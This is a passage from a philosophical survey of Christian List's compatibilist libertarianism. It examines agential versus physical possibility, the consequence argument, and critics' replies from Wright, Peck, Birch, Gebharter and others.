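John Maier agrees with List that decision theorists' talk of options matters for the free will debate, but he gives options a different role. In *The Agentive Modalities* (2013), he treats the idea of an option as *primitive*, meaning he does not define it in terms of anything else and uses it to explain other notions. In *Options and Agency* (2022), he proposes understanding ability, skill and free will in terms of options. On this view, having an option is a basic kind of possibility that belongs to agents.

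List, by contrast, defines what is possible for an agent in terms of agential histories, so he has an explicit account of how the agent's possibilities relate to physical ones. In the draft List read while working on his own paper, Maier took no explicit position on that relation or on whether determinism rules out free will.

If options are primitive, we need not count Kenny's lucky spelling as an option merely because it might happen. We can say that tossing the coin was an option and getting the right answer was not. But an incompatibilist who doubts that a determined agent has more than one option will want an argument, and treating options as primitive does not provide one. List's definition lets us check, at least in a small model, whether several actions are possible. But it also counts lucky results as possible, so he would need the repair that Storrs-Fox suggested, or something like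 it, to turn agential possibility into ability. Someone could accept List's top-down argument and understand its conclusion in Maier's way, because premise 3 is that theories of behaviour attribute options to people, and it does not define an option.

### Are options a useful fiction?

An instrumentalist about electrons thinks physicists can use the concept to predict what we observe without believing that electrons exist. Someone could take the same view of option sets. On that view, an economist who lists a diner's options as "soup, salad, bread" has a convenient way to predict the diner's order, but makes no claim about what the diner could have done.

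List replies that no one who accepts the naturalistic ontological attitude can consistently hold this view. That is correct, but it only shows that the instrumentalist must reject premise 1, which an instrumentalist already does. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether a theory's success is a reason to believe in the unobservable things it mentions. List's argument is addressed to people who think it is, and has little force for others.

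Even realists rarely believe every part of a successful theory. Engineers could not design ships without treating water as a continuous substance, yet they know that it consists of molecules. Economists often treat people as perfectly consistent in their preferences, though nobody is. So a realist who believes in electrons and beliefs still has to ask whether option sets describe people or are only a simplification. List says that his premise holds when we understand theories of agency "literally", but the engineer's theory of water is false when understood literally.

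List's best response is that we explain what people do by their options as well as their beliefs and desires, and few people regard beliefs and desires as fictions. If we accept that the diner really wanted something warm because this helps to explain her order, we need a reason to doubt that she really had options. The reason can't just be that options would conflict with deterministic physics, since the formal model shows that the two are compatible. List also warns that if free will were a fiction, much of the basis of criminal law would be too. That would be a serious consequence, but it isn't evidence that people have options.

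### Could physics replace psychology?

The reductionist's objection is that our need for psychology might be temporary. In a comment on List's Brains Blog post *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, Michael Payton imagines a future supercomputer that could describe the taxi driver's choices entirely as patterns of firing neurons. If so, he writes, we talk about choices because our minds are limited, which makes such talk convenient rather than indispensable. In *Free Will Is Real*, List told Horgan that even if we could describe behaviour at that level, we would miss the beliefs and preferences that most naturally explain people's decisions.

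List also argues that reduction would fail in principle. To reduce a mental property, such as wanting soup, we would need a physical definition that fits all and only the physical states in which someone wants soup. If there are infinitely many possible physical states, then there are too many sets of states for even an infinitely long list to include them all. But definitions are finite strings of words or symbols, and an infinite list could include all of them. So almost all sets of physical states have no definition, and List concludes that it would be highly exceptional if the set for wanting soup had one.

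The mathematics is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow without a further assumption. Almost all numbers between 0 and 1 also lack a finite definition, for the same reason, yet every number in a physics textbook has one. The properties that psychologists study are not a random sample of all possible sets of physical states, so we can infer little about them from the general scarcity of definitions. Temperature, for example, is multiply realizable but still has a short physical definition in a gas like helium.

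As a fallback, List suggests that wanting soup and its physical counterpart might explain different things even if nobody could have one without the other. Wanting soup can give someone a reason to order it, while a pattern of neurons can only cause her to. The philosopher Gideon Rosen objected that if the two properties are identical, the physical one has whatever explanatory role the mental one has. List answers that properties that always occur together may still be distinct. He concedes that this way of counting properties is complicated and has theoretical drawbacks, and says his case against reduction rests mainly on the scarcity of definitions.

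The failure of these arguments would damage List's view less than it seems. If scientists found a physical definition for every mental property, many physical states would still correspond to one agential state, and agential histories could still branch. List thinks a reduction would threaten his view only if it led us to stop using psychological descriptions altogether. Premise 2 is therefore stronger than he needs. He needs only that scientists keep using psychology to explain behaviour, which is far less contested than the claim that reduction is impossible.

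### Options that exist only in the chooser's mind

Jesús Zamora, another reader of The Brains Blog, accepts that people make choices and that science cannot explain their behaviour without referring to those choices. But he thinks choosing only requires *imagining* alternatives. He can consider standing up in the next second and decide to stay in his chair, and standing up never has to be a real possibility. Rosen raised the same issue about List's book. On this view, decision theory needs only options that are open as far as the chooser knows.

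The example of the bread seems to support them. If the kitchen has run out of bread and nobody has told the diner, she still sees it on the menu, no longer feels that soup is the stingy choice, and orders the soup. Her false belief that she could order bread is enough to change her choice. Likewise, Ann would make Ben the larger offer if she wrongly thought that he could refuse.

List replies that economists do not generally think of options this way. They distinguish the "consideration set", the options a chooser pays attention to, from the larger set available to her. This distinction would make no sense if an option were simply something the chooser had in mind. This is a good reply to the claim that options are wholly imaginary, but it does not establish List's own view. An economist can take "bread is available" to mean that the diner would get it if she ordered it. List rejects this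 conditional reading of "can" as too weak, but economists may need nothing stronger.

List also thinks it would be a double standard to treat the possibilities of chemistry and biology as real but those of economics as imaginary. He adds that if people never had more than one option, everyone who deliberates would be making a systematic mistake. We might have to accept this if determinism ruled out alternatives, but on his account it does not. How serious the mistake would be depends on what people believe when they deliberate. If the diner believes she will get whichever dish she orders, she is right even in a world where her psychology settles the order. She is mistaken only if she also believes that her whole history up to now, including her desires and memories, leaves both orders open.

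The scoring rule in the bread example also exposes a gap between the two halves of List's case, because an action can be among the options in a good explanation without being possible by his formal definition. Suppose it is a strict law of the diner's psychology that she orders the dish with the highest total. An economist would still list the bread among her options and would still need it to explain why she orders the soup. But there would be no agential history in which she had the same beliefs, tastes and menu and ordered the bread, so ordering it would not be agentially possible.

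List tries to close the gap by denying that real theories of behaviour contain such laws. The economist Itzhak Gilboa agrees that rational choice theory treats several actions as open to the agent, but cannot see how to reconcile this with our ability to predict what people will do. List replies that an action can be likely without the others being impossible. Many theories of choice also allow for *akrasia*, acting against one's own better judgement, so they do not treat beliefs and preferences as settling what a person does. If List is right, ordering the bread remains possible for the diner because people occasionally order things they like less. The evidence for that has to come from psychologists' findings about how closely behaviour follows preference, because their models would include the same options either way.

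## Does "can" change its meaning between the two levels?

If the diner's agential history branches in a deterministic world, List and the incompatibilist can agree that she could have ordered the salad given that history, and that she could not have ordered it given the complete physical past and the laws of nature. They disagree about which of these claims answers the original question of whether she could have done otherwise with everything as it was.

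The incompatibilist accuses List of *equivocation*, using one word in two senses within an argument so that the conclusion does not follow. List grants that freedom requires the ability to do otherwise on the modal reading, with everything else as it was. An incompatibilist takes "everything" to include the ions in the diner's brain. List then shows that a person in a deterministic world can do otherwise, but he holds only her agential history fixed. This is like answering a question about which group could follow the digit 0 by correctly stating what could follow Low.

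Elzein and Pernu (2017), in *Supervenient freedom and the free will deadlock*, explain why views like List's look so promising. Defenders of these views seem to agree with incompatibilists that people can do otherwise only if they can do so in their actual circumstances, with the past and the laws held constant, and still to reconcile this ability with physical determinism. But if "the past" means only the agential past, they agree with incompatibilists less than they seem to.

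List returns the charge. He thinks that incompatibilists slide from physical possibility to possibility for an agent. Their basic argument uses "can" both in premise 1, about what freedom requires, and in premise 2, about what determinism rules out. Three combinations of senses matter:

| "Can" in premise 1 | "Can" in premise 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Physical | Valid, but List rejects premise 1 |
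| Agential | Agential | Valid, but List rejects premise 2 |
| Agential | Physical | List accepts both premises, but the conclusion does not follow |

The third row is the argument that List accuses incompatibilists of making. A careful incompatibilist avoids it by using the physical sense throughout and saying so. List also defines his sense openly. When both sides do this, neither equivocates. That leaves the verbal question of which sense speakers have in mind when they ask whether someone could have done otherwise, and the substantive question of which sense matters for freedom.

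### What we mean and what matters

*Compatibilist Libertarianism* (Wright 2022) similarly distinguishes diagnostic compatibilists, who analyse what we already mean by "could have done otherwise", from prescriptive ones, who recommend a sense for us to adopt. Wright finds it unclear which kind List is. List seems to be describing ordinary usage when he appeals to Kratzer's account of "can", but he seems to be recommending a sense, whatever we meant before, when he appeals to the naturalistic ontological attitude.

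Wright cites as evidence a passage in which List imagines waking up to headlines announcing that determinism is true. List thinks we would not, and should not, abandon responsibility and punishment. To keep nearly everything we believe about free will, we would need only "the mildest revision of our technical vocabulary", a shift from physical to agential possibility. But Wright observes that a revision replaces one concept with another, which makes it unclear why List should care whether his concept matches ordinary speech.

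List could answer that only philosophers would have to revise anything, since ordinary speakers never defined "can" by the complete physical past. This answer is consistent, but he would have to defend its claim about ordinary speakers, and Kratzer's semantics does not settle the dispute between him and the incompatibilist.

Knowing how speakers use "can" would not settle what freedom requires. If linguists found that speakers hold only agential facts fixed, an incompatibilist could reply that freedom requires more than the ordinary "can" expresses. If they found that speakers hold every physical fact fixed, List could recommend a different usage. The findings would still affect which side owes an argument. Wright concedes that the incompatibilist would owe a reply if List had derived his sense of possibility from an analysis of ordinary language and practice, but he thinks that List has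 not done so.

### Explaining people and blaming them

Wright mainly objects that List "talks past" the traditional problem. He accepts the formal model and agrees that economists and psychologists need option sets. But they use option sets to explain what people do, and they take no position on when anyone deserves blame. Having the alternatives their theories require might therefore not be enough to make blame fair. Wright says that Elzein and Pernu published a similar criticism and that he developed his own independently.

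A defender of List might argue that folk psychology is also a successful theory of behaviour, and that we ordinarily blame people only when they could have done otherwise. If we accept whatever folk psychology requires, we seem to get the alternatives that blame requires. Wright replies that an anthropologist can explain an ancient ritual without showing that anyone was justified in performing it. He also imagines alien observers who can model our behaviour only by attributing to us detailed incompatibilist beliefs about control. Their model could succeed even if we had no such control, and our practice of blaming one another would then be unjustified by its own standards.

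List replied to Wright in correspondence that responsibility and agency both belong to the agential level, and that debates about responsibility draw on talk of intentions and choices, never on particle physics. He concluded that we should also test the factual premises of claims about responsibility at that level. Wright agrees that the alternatives in question are alternatives for agents, but denies that this makes them the same alternatives that List's argument establishes. Blame may require an agent's options to be open in some further way that doesn't matter when we explain what the agent does.

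List has a better reply available. Courts ask whether a defendant intended to kill, and the intention that helps to justify a conviction is the same one that explains the killing. Nobody supposes that blame requires a second, deeper kind of intention. Unless we have a special reason to treat options differently, the options that explain an action should also be the ones that bear on blame. Incompatibilists can offer such a reason, because the consequence argument applies to options and not to intentions. So Wright's objection depends on the consequence argument, or on some other ground for thinking that blame requires physically open alternatives. By itself, it shows that List's case has a gap, but not that his conclusion is false. Wright says as much. When a referee asked for an example in which agential alternatives are not enough for responsibility, he replied that his criticism did not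 depend on having one, though he also offered a case about atoms fired at a slit.

Menges (2021) argues that List's account does not rule out the most plausible form of incompatibilism, and that an approach based on levels should be guided by the moral level. We would first ask what makes blame fair, then look for the kind of possibility that fair blame requires. This would address the substantive question directly.

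### The conditional reading again?

List rejects the conditional reading of "can" as too weak. In *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism*, Peck (2018) argues that List falls back into something like it. Peck calls a reading hypothetical if an agent has alternatives under it only on the supposition that something had been different. He thinks List's reading is hypothetical because List has to suppose a different physical past.

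To show this, Peck introduces a "meta-level" that combines the physical and agential levels. Biologists, he points out, often describe an organism at several levels at once. At the combined level, the diner's state is a pair, her physical state together with her agential state, and what is possible depends on the laws and histories of both levels and on the supervenience of one on the other. Peck then relies on an asymmetry between necessity and possibility. If an outcome is necessary given some of the facts, it stays necessary when we add more facts. An outcome that is possible given some of the facts may turn out to be impossible when we add the rest. A version of the consequence argument follows:

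1. If physical determinism is true, the diner's next physical state is physically necessary.
2. So that physical state is also necessary at the combined level.
3. By supervenience, it is necessary at the combined level that if that physical state occurs, she orders the soup.
4. So it is necessary at the combined level that she orders the soup.

In the digit system, the combined state at time 1 is (0, Low), which can only lead to (1, Low). So High is impossible at the combined level, though it is possible at the coarse level.

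Peck also thinks that List cannot dismiss reasoning across levels, because List and Pivato's own result depends on it. They claim that coarse histories can branch even when the underlying physics is deterministic, which is interesting only because each coarse history must come from a lawful physical one. If the two levels did not constrain each other, determinism at one and indeterminism at the other would be trivially consistent.

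This seems right, and so does the argument, but its conclusion is weaker than it looks. Every physical state comes with exactly one agential state, so the pairs match the physical states one for one. Possibility at the combined level is therefore physical possibility with agential labels attached. List already denies that physical possibility is the right test of freedom, and he has the same reason to deny that combined-level possibility is. Peck regards this as List's best reply but doubts that List can show physics is irrelevant to freedom. He notes that a decision to go on vacation has physical as well as agential consequences, including where the constituents of the traveller's body end up.

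List's reading also differs from the conditional reading in the cases that made him reject the conditional one. Danielle can pick up the blond puppy on the conditional reading, but not on List's, because no history that shares her psychology up to that moment continues with her picking it up. Peck establishes that on both readings, the alternatives are in situations that differ physically from the actual one.

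In *On List's compatibilist libertarianism*, Dwayne Moore and Sara Ugljesic (2022) also argue that List's combination of ideas fails. They describe it as a mixture of libertarianism, which gives agents alternative possibilities, and physical determinism, which makes physical effects necessary. List's natural reply is again that the effects are necessary in one sense while the alternatives are possible in another. A critic then has to explain why physical necessity should rule out an option in the agential sense, and the obvious explanation to try is supervenience.

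### Which past stays fixed?

Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, make a related objection without adding a new level. Compatibilists who accept that freedom requires alternatives have traditionally answered the consequence argument by giving up one of its assumptions. *Multiple-pasts* compatibilists give up the fixity of the past, saying that the diner could have ordered the salad, although the past would have been different if she had. *Local-miracle* compatibilists instead say that the laws of nature would have been different. Neither group says she has the power to change the past or break a law, but both accept a consequence that many philosophers find hard to believe. Cyr and Gilley call List's compatibilism "easy" because it appears to avoid such consequences. They argue that it does not, because if we hold fixed the whole physical past and the laws, only one physical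 future is possible, and by supervenience that future contains only one course of action.

List's formal model keeps the laws fixed but gives up the assumption that the physical past is fixed. Every history in Ω obeys the actual laws, and in a deterministic world two different histories in Ω cannot have the same physical past. Any history in which the diner orders the salad therefore has a different physical past from hers. At the physical level, then, List is a multiple-pasts compatibilist. His distinctive contribution is to require that these pasts match the actual one in everything that a theory of agency describes.

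List would resist this description. In *What's wrong with the consequence argument* (2019), he argues that the consequence argument rests on a category mistake because it mixes the physical and agential levels. Van Inwagen's operator N concerns what people have a choice about, so it belongs to the language of agency. The premises NH and NL apply it to the distant physical past and the laws of physics. List doubts that such mixed statements are well formed. He accepts joining statements from different levels with "and", "or" and "if", but not placing a physical statement inside an agential operator.

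Cyr and Gilley answer List with ordinary examples. It makes sense to say that nobody has a choice about whether there is beer in the fridge. It seems to make equal sense to say that someone who could put an electron in the particle collider at CERN by pressing a button has a choice about whether there is one there. List's prohibition therefore looks too strong as a claim about what we can meaningfully say.

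List doesn't need the prohibition, because he can allow the mixed statements and call some of them false. Suppose NH means that nobody can do anything such that, if she did it, H might be false. On List's account, the diner can order the salad. If she did so in a world with the same deterministic laws, the distant past would have been physically different, since van Inwagen's determinism fixes the past as well as the future. So NH is false. This answers the consequence argument, but it has the drawback that Cyr and Gilley named.

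Letting the past vary may be less of a problem for List than for other compatibilists. When people say that the past is fixed, they usually mean things like promises, injuries and missed trains, and these stay the same across List's alternative histories if they belong to the agential past. The incompatibilist can reply that we believe small or unnoticed past events are just as fixed, including what happened to an ion last year.

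Cyr and Gilley also compare List's agent to someone playing a video game. The current state of the game could arise from either of two strings of code, one leading deterministically to outcome B and the other to outcome B*. They think a player who learned that the first string was running would be right to conclude that she had no genuine alternative to B. But the example is persuasive partly because the player is outside the code. If the code settles the outcome whatever buttons she presses, the outcome is fated, which the diner's order is not. In a proper comparison, the code would also realise the player's thinking, and then it is much less obvious that learning about the code would show that she had no choice.

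Cyr and Gilley expect the complaint that they beg the question by letting physics constrain psychology. They reply that List himself says psychology supervenes on physics. That is fair, but List can accept the constraint and still deny that it determines which possibilities matter. Cyr and Gilley would count it as progress if he used psychology to give a new reason to think that the actual past does not constrain what we can do. His top-down argument is the obvious candidate, since it concerns which description of the past we should consult. To meet their demand, he would have to extend it from explaining behaviour to freedom, the step that Wright finds missing.

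In *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*, Sekatskaya and Gebharter (2024) argue that List's position is consistent only as a variety of classical compatibilism, that this is "not that bad", and that his side should accept it because doing so avoids several recent objections. List would have to give up the claim that he has given libertarians the alternatives they wanted. He could still claim that a person could have done otherwise in a deterministic world, and defenders of this claim could argue openly for holding the agential past fixed and letting the rest vary.

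### Bringing the alternative about

*On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will* (Galeazzi and Rendsvig, 2022) objects that List gives a formal model without saying what agential possibility amounts to. Galeazzi and Rendsvig agree that the model is consistent and that its histories branch as he claims, but they consider two interpretations of the branching and find neither satisfactory. On the first, the possible futures are those the agent cannot rule out, which would make her freedom an illusion due to ignorance. On the second, they are the futures she is able to bring about.

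The digits help to explain what they find wrong with the second interpretation. The digit is 0 and the next will be 1. High comes next only if the digit is 2, which leads to 7. Galeazzi and Rendsvig ask how an agent in state 0 could bring High about, and they consider three ways:

- She could make 7 follow 0. Two histories would then merge, and she would have altered what is physically possible.
- She could make the two histories exchange pasts, so that 7 follows 0 and 1 follows 2.
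- She could jump from her own history into the other one, so that the digit is suddenly 2.

No human being has powers like these, and Galeazzi and Rendsvig conclude that Low is the only outcome she can bring about.

A multiple-pasts compatibilist would reject all three ways. On this view, "the diner could have ordered the salad" means that there is a possible history in which she orders it and the physical past was slightly different all along. She does not need to redirect any ions in that history. Galeazzi and Rendsvig assume that an ability to do otherwise must be an ability to reach a different future starting from the present physical state. This assumption applies the fixity of the physical past to the moment of choice.

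Galeazzi and Rendsvig's second argument concerns what they call *actual* indeterminism. They assume that at each time exactly one physical state and one agential state obtain, and that the actual agential state supervenes on the actual physical one. Given determinism, the present physical state then fixes every later agential state. List has a reply to this in an article they quote. He takes indeterminism to mean that the present *agential* state does not settle the later ones, and he holds that its definition should not mention physical states at all. Galeazzi and Rendsvig accept this as a statement about the model, but they deny that it gives anyone freedom, because the actual agential history can unfold in only one way.

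Galeazzi and Rendsvig's definition of actual indeterminism requires two actual agential histories that agree up to some time and then diverge. But if exactly one agential state obtains at each time, there is only one actual agential history, even in a world where physics is indeterministic. Taken literally, the definition implies that even the libertarian's agent would not be free. Galeazzi and Rendsvig presumably mean histories that are still open given the actual physical state. Their definition then requires alternatives to be physically possible, which is the requirement List rejected from the start.

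They recommend abstaining, rather than siding with the incompatibilist, until someone specifies how physical and agential states are related. For comparison, they give a Danish sentence meaning roughly that Sofia is a maiden and an Italian one meaning roughly that Sofia is married. A reader who knows neither language cannot tell whether the sentences are compatible, even if told that a translation exists.

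This caution is reasonable about alternatives in List's sense, because whether agential histories branch depends on the details of how agential states relate to physical states. The incompatibilist doesn't need those details to rule out alternatives in the physical sense. If agential states supervene on physical states in any way, deterministic physics leaves only one future at both levels.

### What a coarse description leaves out

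On the remaining reading, agential possibility is only a kind of ignorance. Cyr and Gilley hold that if we consider only the facts that psychologists describe, we may be unable to predict which agential state will come next, but that this is a limitation on our part, because the physical facts have already settled it. They find hints of this view in List's book, where he defends talk of free will on the grounds that physics would do little to help us understand people.

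The objection covers two kinds of ignorance. One is the agent's own, as in Galeazzi and Rendsvig's first interpretation. This does not fit List's account, because his agential state includes the agent's surroundings. The diner who has not heard that the bread has run out may expect to get some, but getting it is not agentially possible for her if the description of her surroundings includes the lack of bread. A friend who knows her well may be certain that she will order the soup, but that certainty does not make it agentially impossible for her to order the salad.

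The other kind of ignorance is that of anyone who uses the coarse description. Peck reports List and Pivato's answer that we may introduce a level of description because we cannot cope with the physical detail, but once we have introduced it, what is possible at that level is an objective matter. The digit example supports this, since "High can follow Low" stays true even for someone who knows that the present digit is 0. She will not expect High next, but she has learned nothing that makes the general statement false.

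Peck replies that such reasons for separating the levels cannot justify a ban on combining them. Nobody could in practice derive psychology from physics, but nobody could work out which futures are consistent with the world's complete physical history either, and List's model idealises away that limit. If we may idealise about each level separately, we may also idealise about both together.

So List should concede that the combined question makes sense and has a clear answer. But it is then hard to say what his own answer tells us about one diner on one evening. An insurer can truly say that a forty-year-old smoker can live to ninety, but this is false of a particular smoker with an undetected fatal tumour. An incompatibilist will say that the diner's ions are like the tumour. People in her state of mind sometimes order the salad, but she, with those ions, could not have.

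List can reply that doctors count tumours as limits on how long a person can live, whereas no theory of choice includes the position of an ion among the limits on what a person can choose. The incompatibilist will answer that the ion's position made the difference on this occasion, whether or not any theory of choice mentions it. Whittle distinguishes global from local abilities, and the ability of List's diner is both. It is local with respect to her psychology, because everything she believes, wants and remembers that evening stays fixed, and global with respect to physics, because everyone who shares her agential history has it, wherever their ions are. List has described freedom if it requires only that nothing in the agent's mind or surroundings rules out the alternative, but not if it requires abilities that are local in every respect.

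## Does physical determinism rule out alternatives at the agent's level as well?

Some critics grant List his sense of "can" and argue that his view still fails. They accept that there are two levels, that agential states supervene on physical ones, and that what matters is which actions are possible at the agent's level. They then try to derive from physical determinism that only one action is possible at that level. List agrees that a successful derivation would refute him. His defenders therefore have to find a step to reject in each derivation, and to ask whether rejecting it is harder to defend than denying that the past, or the laws of nature, are fixed, as other compatibilists already do.

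### Six variables

Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, puts both levels into one probabilistic model. The variables P0, P1 and P2 stand for the physical state of a system at three successive times, and A0, A1 and A2 stand for the agent's state at the same times. A history is possible if its probability is greater than zero. The probabilities have to meet three conditions:

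- **Physical determinism.** Given the physical state at one time, every physical state at the next time has probability 1 or 0.
- **Supervenience.** Given a physical state, one agential state has probability 1. Different agential states also go with different probabilities for the physical states beneath them.
- **Multiple realizability.** Given some agential state, at least one physical state has a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

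In his example the physical variables have three values and the agential variables have two. Each physical value leads to the same value at the next time. (The numbers are only labels, so value 1 can stand for different physical states at different times.)

| Physical value | Probability at the start | A0 | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

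Suppose A1 = 1 means the diner is hesitating and A1 = 0 means she has already settled on soup, while A2 = 0 means she orders soup and A2 = 1 means she orders salad. The probability that she hesitates is 0.8, of which 0.3 leads to soup and 0.5 to salad. Given that she is hesitating, the probability of soup is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and the probability of salad is 0.625. The agential histories branch although the physical ones do not, as List says they can.

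Gebharter then asks what the starting probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 could mean. He distinguishes between showing that an agent can *be* free in a deterministic world and showing that she can *feel* free in one. Probabilities between 0 and 1, he argues, suit only the second project, where they measure how little the agent knows about her own physical state. List is engaged in the first. In a deterministic world the system is in one particular physical state, which the past and the laws have settled, so that state should have probability 1. The complete argument is then:

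1. Free will requires possible histories to branch at the agential level.
2. If determinism is true, the past and the laws settle the system's starting state, so one value of P0 has probability 1.
3. Given determinism, that value gives one value of P1 and one value of P2 probability 1.
4. By supervenience, each of these physical values gives one agential value probability 1.
5. So only one agential history has a probability above zero, and the agential level does not branch.
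6. So if determinism is true, nobody has free will.

Once we choose a starting value, only one row of the table remains possible. If it is the second row, the diner orders the soup and the salad has probability zero.

List should reject step 2. The starting probabilities can simply mark which starting states the laws allow, rather than measure anyone's ignorance. Setting one of them to 1 changes the meaning of "possible history" from a history that the laws permit to a history that the laws permit *given the actual starting state*. Three physical histories are possible in the first sense, but only one is possible in the second. List defines determinism as the claim that physical histories never branch, which allows for more than one possible physical history.

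The change also violates one of the model's own conditions, multiple realizability. When a single value of P0 has probability 1, only one physical state at each time has nonzero probability, so no agential state has more than one possible realizer. Gebharter does not need multiple realizability for his derivation, and he could reply that the condition concerns what might have realized the agent's state in other circumstances. But to say that, he has to bring back the wider range of histories that List uses to define agential possibility.

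Rejecting step 2 means letting the actual physical state vary when we ask what the diner can do. This denies that the physical past is fixed, and it has the same drawbacks as any other such denial.

### Fixing both levels at once

The ten-digit system makes it easier to see why the alternatives vanish. Suppose all ten starting digits are equally probable. How probable is it that High comes second?

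| What we hold fixed | Digits that remain | Probability that High comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low and 2 | 2 | 1 |

Once we fix the digit, specifying its group as well rules out nothing more, just as the agential state adds nothing to the physical state at Peck's combined level.

If we accept an argument that we should take both levels into account, we accept the incompatibilist's whole position, even though the argument sounds like a compromise with List.

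### List's answer to the consequence argument

List's *What's wrong with the consequence argument* (2019) responds to van Inwagen by considering three ways to formulate the argument. In a purely physical version, the initial state of the world and the laws make every later physical state physically necessary. List accepts this, but the conclusion is not about actions or what anyone has a choice about. A purely agential version would need the premise that past agential states and the laws of agency fix what people do, which List denies. The third version, van Inwagen's own, mixes the two levels, so List dismisses it as a category mistake.

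In the digit system, the physical version's claim that 1 must follow 0 is true, but it isn't about groups. The agential version requires that Low always be followed by Low, which is false. So List is right that neither version shows that Low must come next for someone whose possibilities depend on the group. The dispute then depends on the mixed version. If it is meaningful, List has to deny its premise that the past is fixed.

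Cyr and Gilley think they can keep the argument's content at the physical level until the last inference. They replace the statement about the action with a physical description of the world at the time the person acts. If no one has a choice about whether that description is true, they say, then no one has a choice about the action that supervenes on it. But the phrase "has a choice about" still belongs to the language of agency, so List could object to it as before. The last inference also needs a premise they do not state, that no one has a choice about which actions go with which physical states.

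### A consequence argument with both levels in it

Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, supplies that premise and a formal way to state it. He defines a *world* as a pair consisting of a physical history and an agential history, and he allows every logically possible pair, including pairs that do not match. The proposition Ψ is true in a world if and only if the world's agential history is the one that the mapping σ assigns to its physical history.

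Birch does not adopt List's definition of which agential histories are accessible. That definition holds only the agential past fixed, and he thinks that it assumes compatibilism from the outset. He leaves agential accessibility undefined and connects it to physics with two *bridging principles*:

- One world is agentially accessible from another at a time if and only if its agential history is agentially accessible from the other's *and* its physical history is physically accessible from the other's. Physical accessibility means sharing the same physical past up to that time.
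- A proposition of any kind is agentially possible in a world at a time if and only if it is true in some world that is agentially accessible from it then.

Birch writes □p when p is true in all worlds at all times, and Np when it is not agentially possible for p to be false. Rule Alpha lets us infer Np from □p, and Rule Beta has the same form as van Inwagen's. Birch's version of Beta is valid, because if p and p → q are true in every accessible world, so is q. The untossed coin, which is a counterexample to van Inwagen's original rule, is not a counterexample to Birch's. If someone could toss it and it might land heads, then there is an accessible world in which it does, so N(the coin does not land heads) is false.

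Let p₀ describe the initial physical state of the universe, let l state the laws of physics, and let a describe the agent's state when she acts. The argument, assessed at the actual world at the time of the action, is:

1. □((p₀ & l & Ψ) → a), from determinism and supervenience.
2. □(p₀ → (l → (Ψ → a))), rearranging 1.
3. N(p₀ → (l → (Ψ → a))), from 2 by Alpha.
4. Np₀, the fixed past.
5. N(l → (Ψ → a)), from 3 and 4 by Beta.
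6. Nl, the fixed laws.
7. N(Ψ → a), from 5 and 6 by Beta.
8. NΨ, the fixed mapping.
9. Na, from 7 and 8 by Beta.

The argument needs two repairs. It should assess the agent's options a moment before the action, which changes nothing else. At the time of the action, the action is already part of the history that List holds fixed, so List could accept the conclusion. The first bridging principle also admits too many worlds. Some of Birch's histories break the actual laws, so a history that matches the actual one until now and then breaks a law counts as physically accessible, which makes line 6 false. Line 8 is also false, because the principle lets the two halves of a pair vary independently. Birch can restore both lines by requiring accessible worlds to obey the actual laws and respect σ. If the actual world is deterministic, it is then the only world that can be accessible, as when we hold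 fixed both "Low" and "0".

Again, List can accept all of this except the requirement that accessible worlds share the actual physical past. Birch expects many compatibilists to be unwilling to reject that requirement, since they accept that nobody can do what is physically impossible. But "physically impossible" can mean contrary to the laws, as floating up to the ceiling is, or contrary to the laws *given the exact physical past*, as ordering the salad is. List's model already rules out actions of the first kind. He can require accessible worlds to obey the laws, respect σ and match the actual agential past, without requiring them to match the physical past. Lines 6 and 8 are then true and line 4 is false.

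List might complain, as he does about similar proposals, that the new operator no longer expresses the ordinary "can". Birch replies that we do say that someone cannot stop a virus mutating, although a mutation is a physical event, and that List's own claim of supervenience connects the two levels. The first reply is weaker than it looks because mutation is a concept from biology rather than physics, and the second does not answer List's narrower complaint about putting physical statements inside an agential operator. Still, Birch has given that operator an exact meaning for physical statements, so dismissing the argument as meaningless is no longer plausible. His charge that List's definition assumes compatibilism is also fair, although his own bridging principle similarly assumes that the physical past is fixed.

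### Atoms at a slit

Wright agrees with List that van Inwagen's argument mixes the levels illegitimately, and offers one that joins them only with "if ... then", which List allows. Suppose you live in London and are wondering on Friday night whether to visit a friend in Manchester the next day. You have the money and the time, and you would be welcome. In the end you stay at home and work. If determinism is true, the atoms of your body were always going to be in London that Saturday, and you can't go to Manchester without them. In general:

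1. If determinism is true, the atoms that make up my body could not have been anywhere else at that time.
2. If those atoms could not have been anywhere else, my body could not have been anywhere else.
3. If my body could not have been anywhere else, I could not have done otherwise.
4. Determinism is true.
5. So I could not have done otherwise.

Wright treats step 1 as a statement about physics and step 3 as one about agents, and thinks both are uncontroversial. Step 2 connects the two levels. He recognises that it would beg the question without independent support, which he draws from the example of a machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if an atom passes through, and a green light comes on if it hits the surrounding surface. The machine is deterministic, but where each atom goes depends on differences too small for the scientists watching to see. On List's account, either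 light can come on at each firing. But when the red light comes on, Wright thinks it is wrong to say that the green light could have come on instead, because that particular atom was bound to go through.

He then adds a detector that measures each atom's velocity after release. By recording many firings, the scientists learn which readings precede which light, without needing laws that connect physics with lights. When they see a reading that always precedes red, they will stop saying that the green light can come on this time, though they may still say that it sometimes does.

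The scientists learn from the reading that the green light *will not* come on. List accepts inferences like this because supervenience guarantees them. Anyone who knows that the digit is 0 can infer that Low comes next. Step 2 requires the stronger conclusion that the light *cannot* come on, in the sense of "cannot" that matters for agents.

List's definition even gives the same answer as the scientists once the detector has displayed its reading. The display is as visible as the lights, so it is part of the higher-level history, and no lawful history with that display continues with green. Adding the detector is like dividing Low into {0, 1, 3, 4} and {2}. But List has to say that the green light would have been possible if nobody had installed a detector, whereas most of us would think the detector only reveals where the atom was going.

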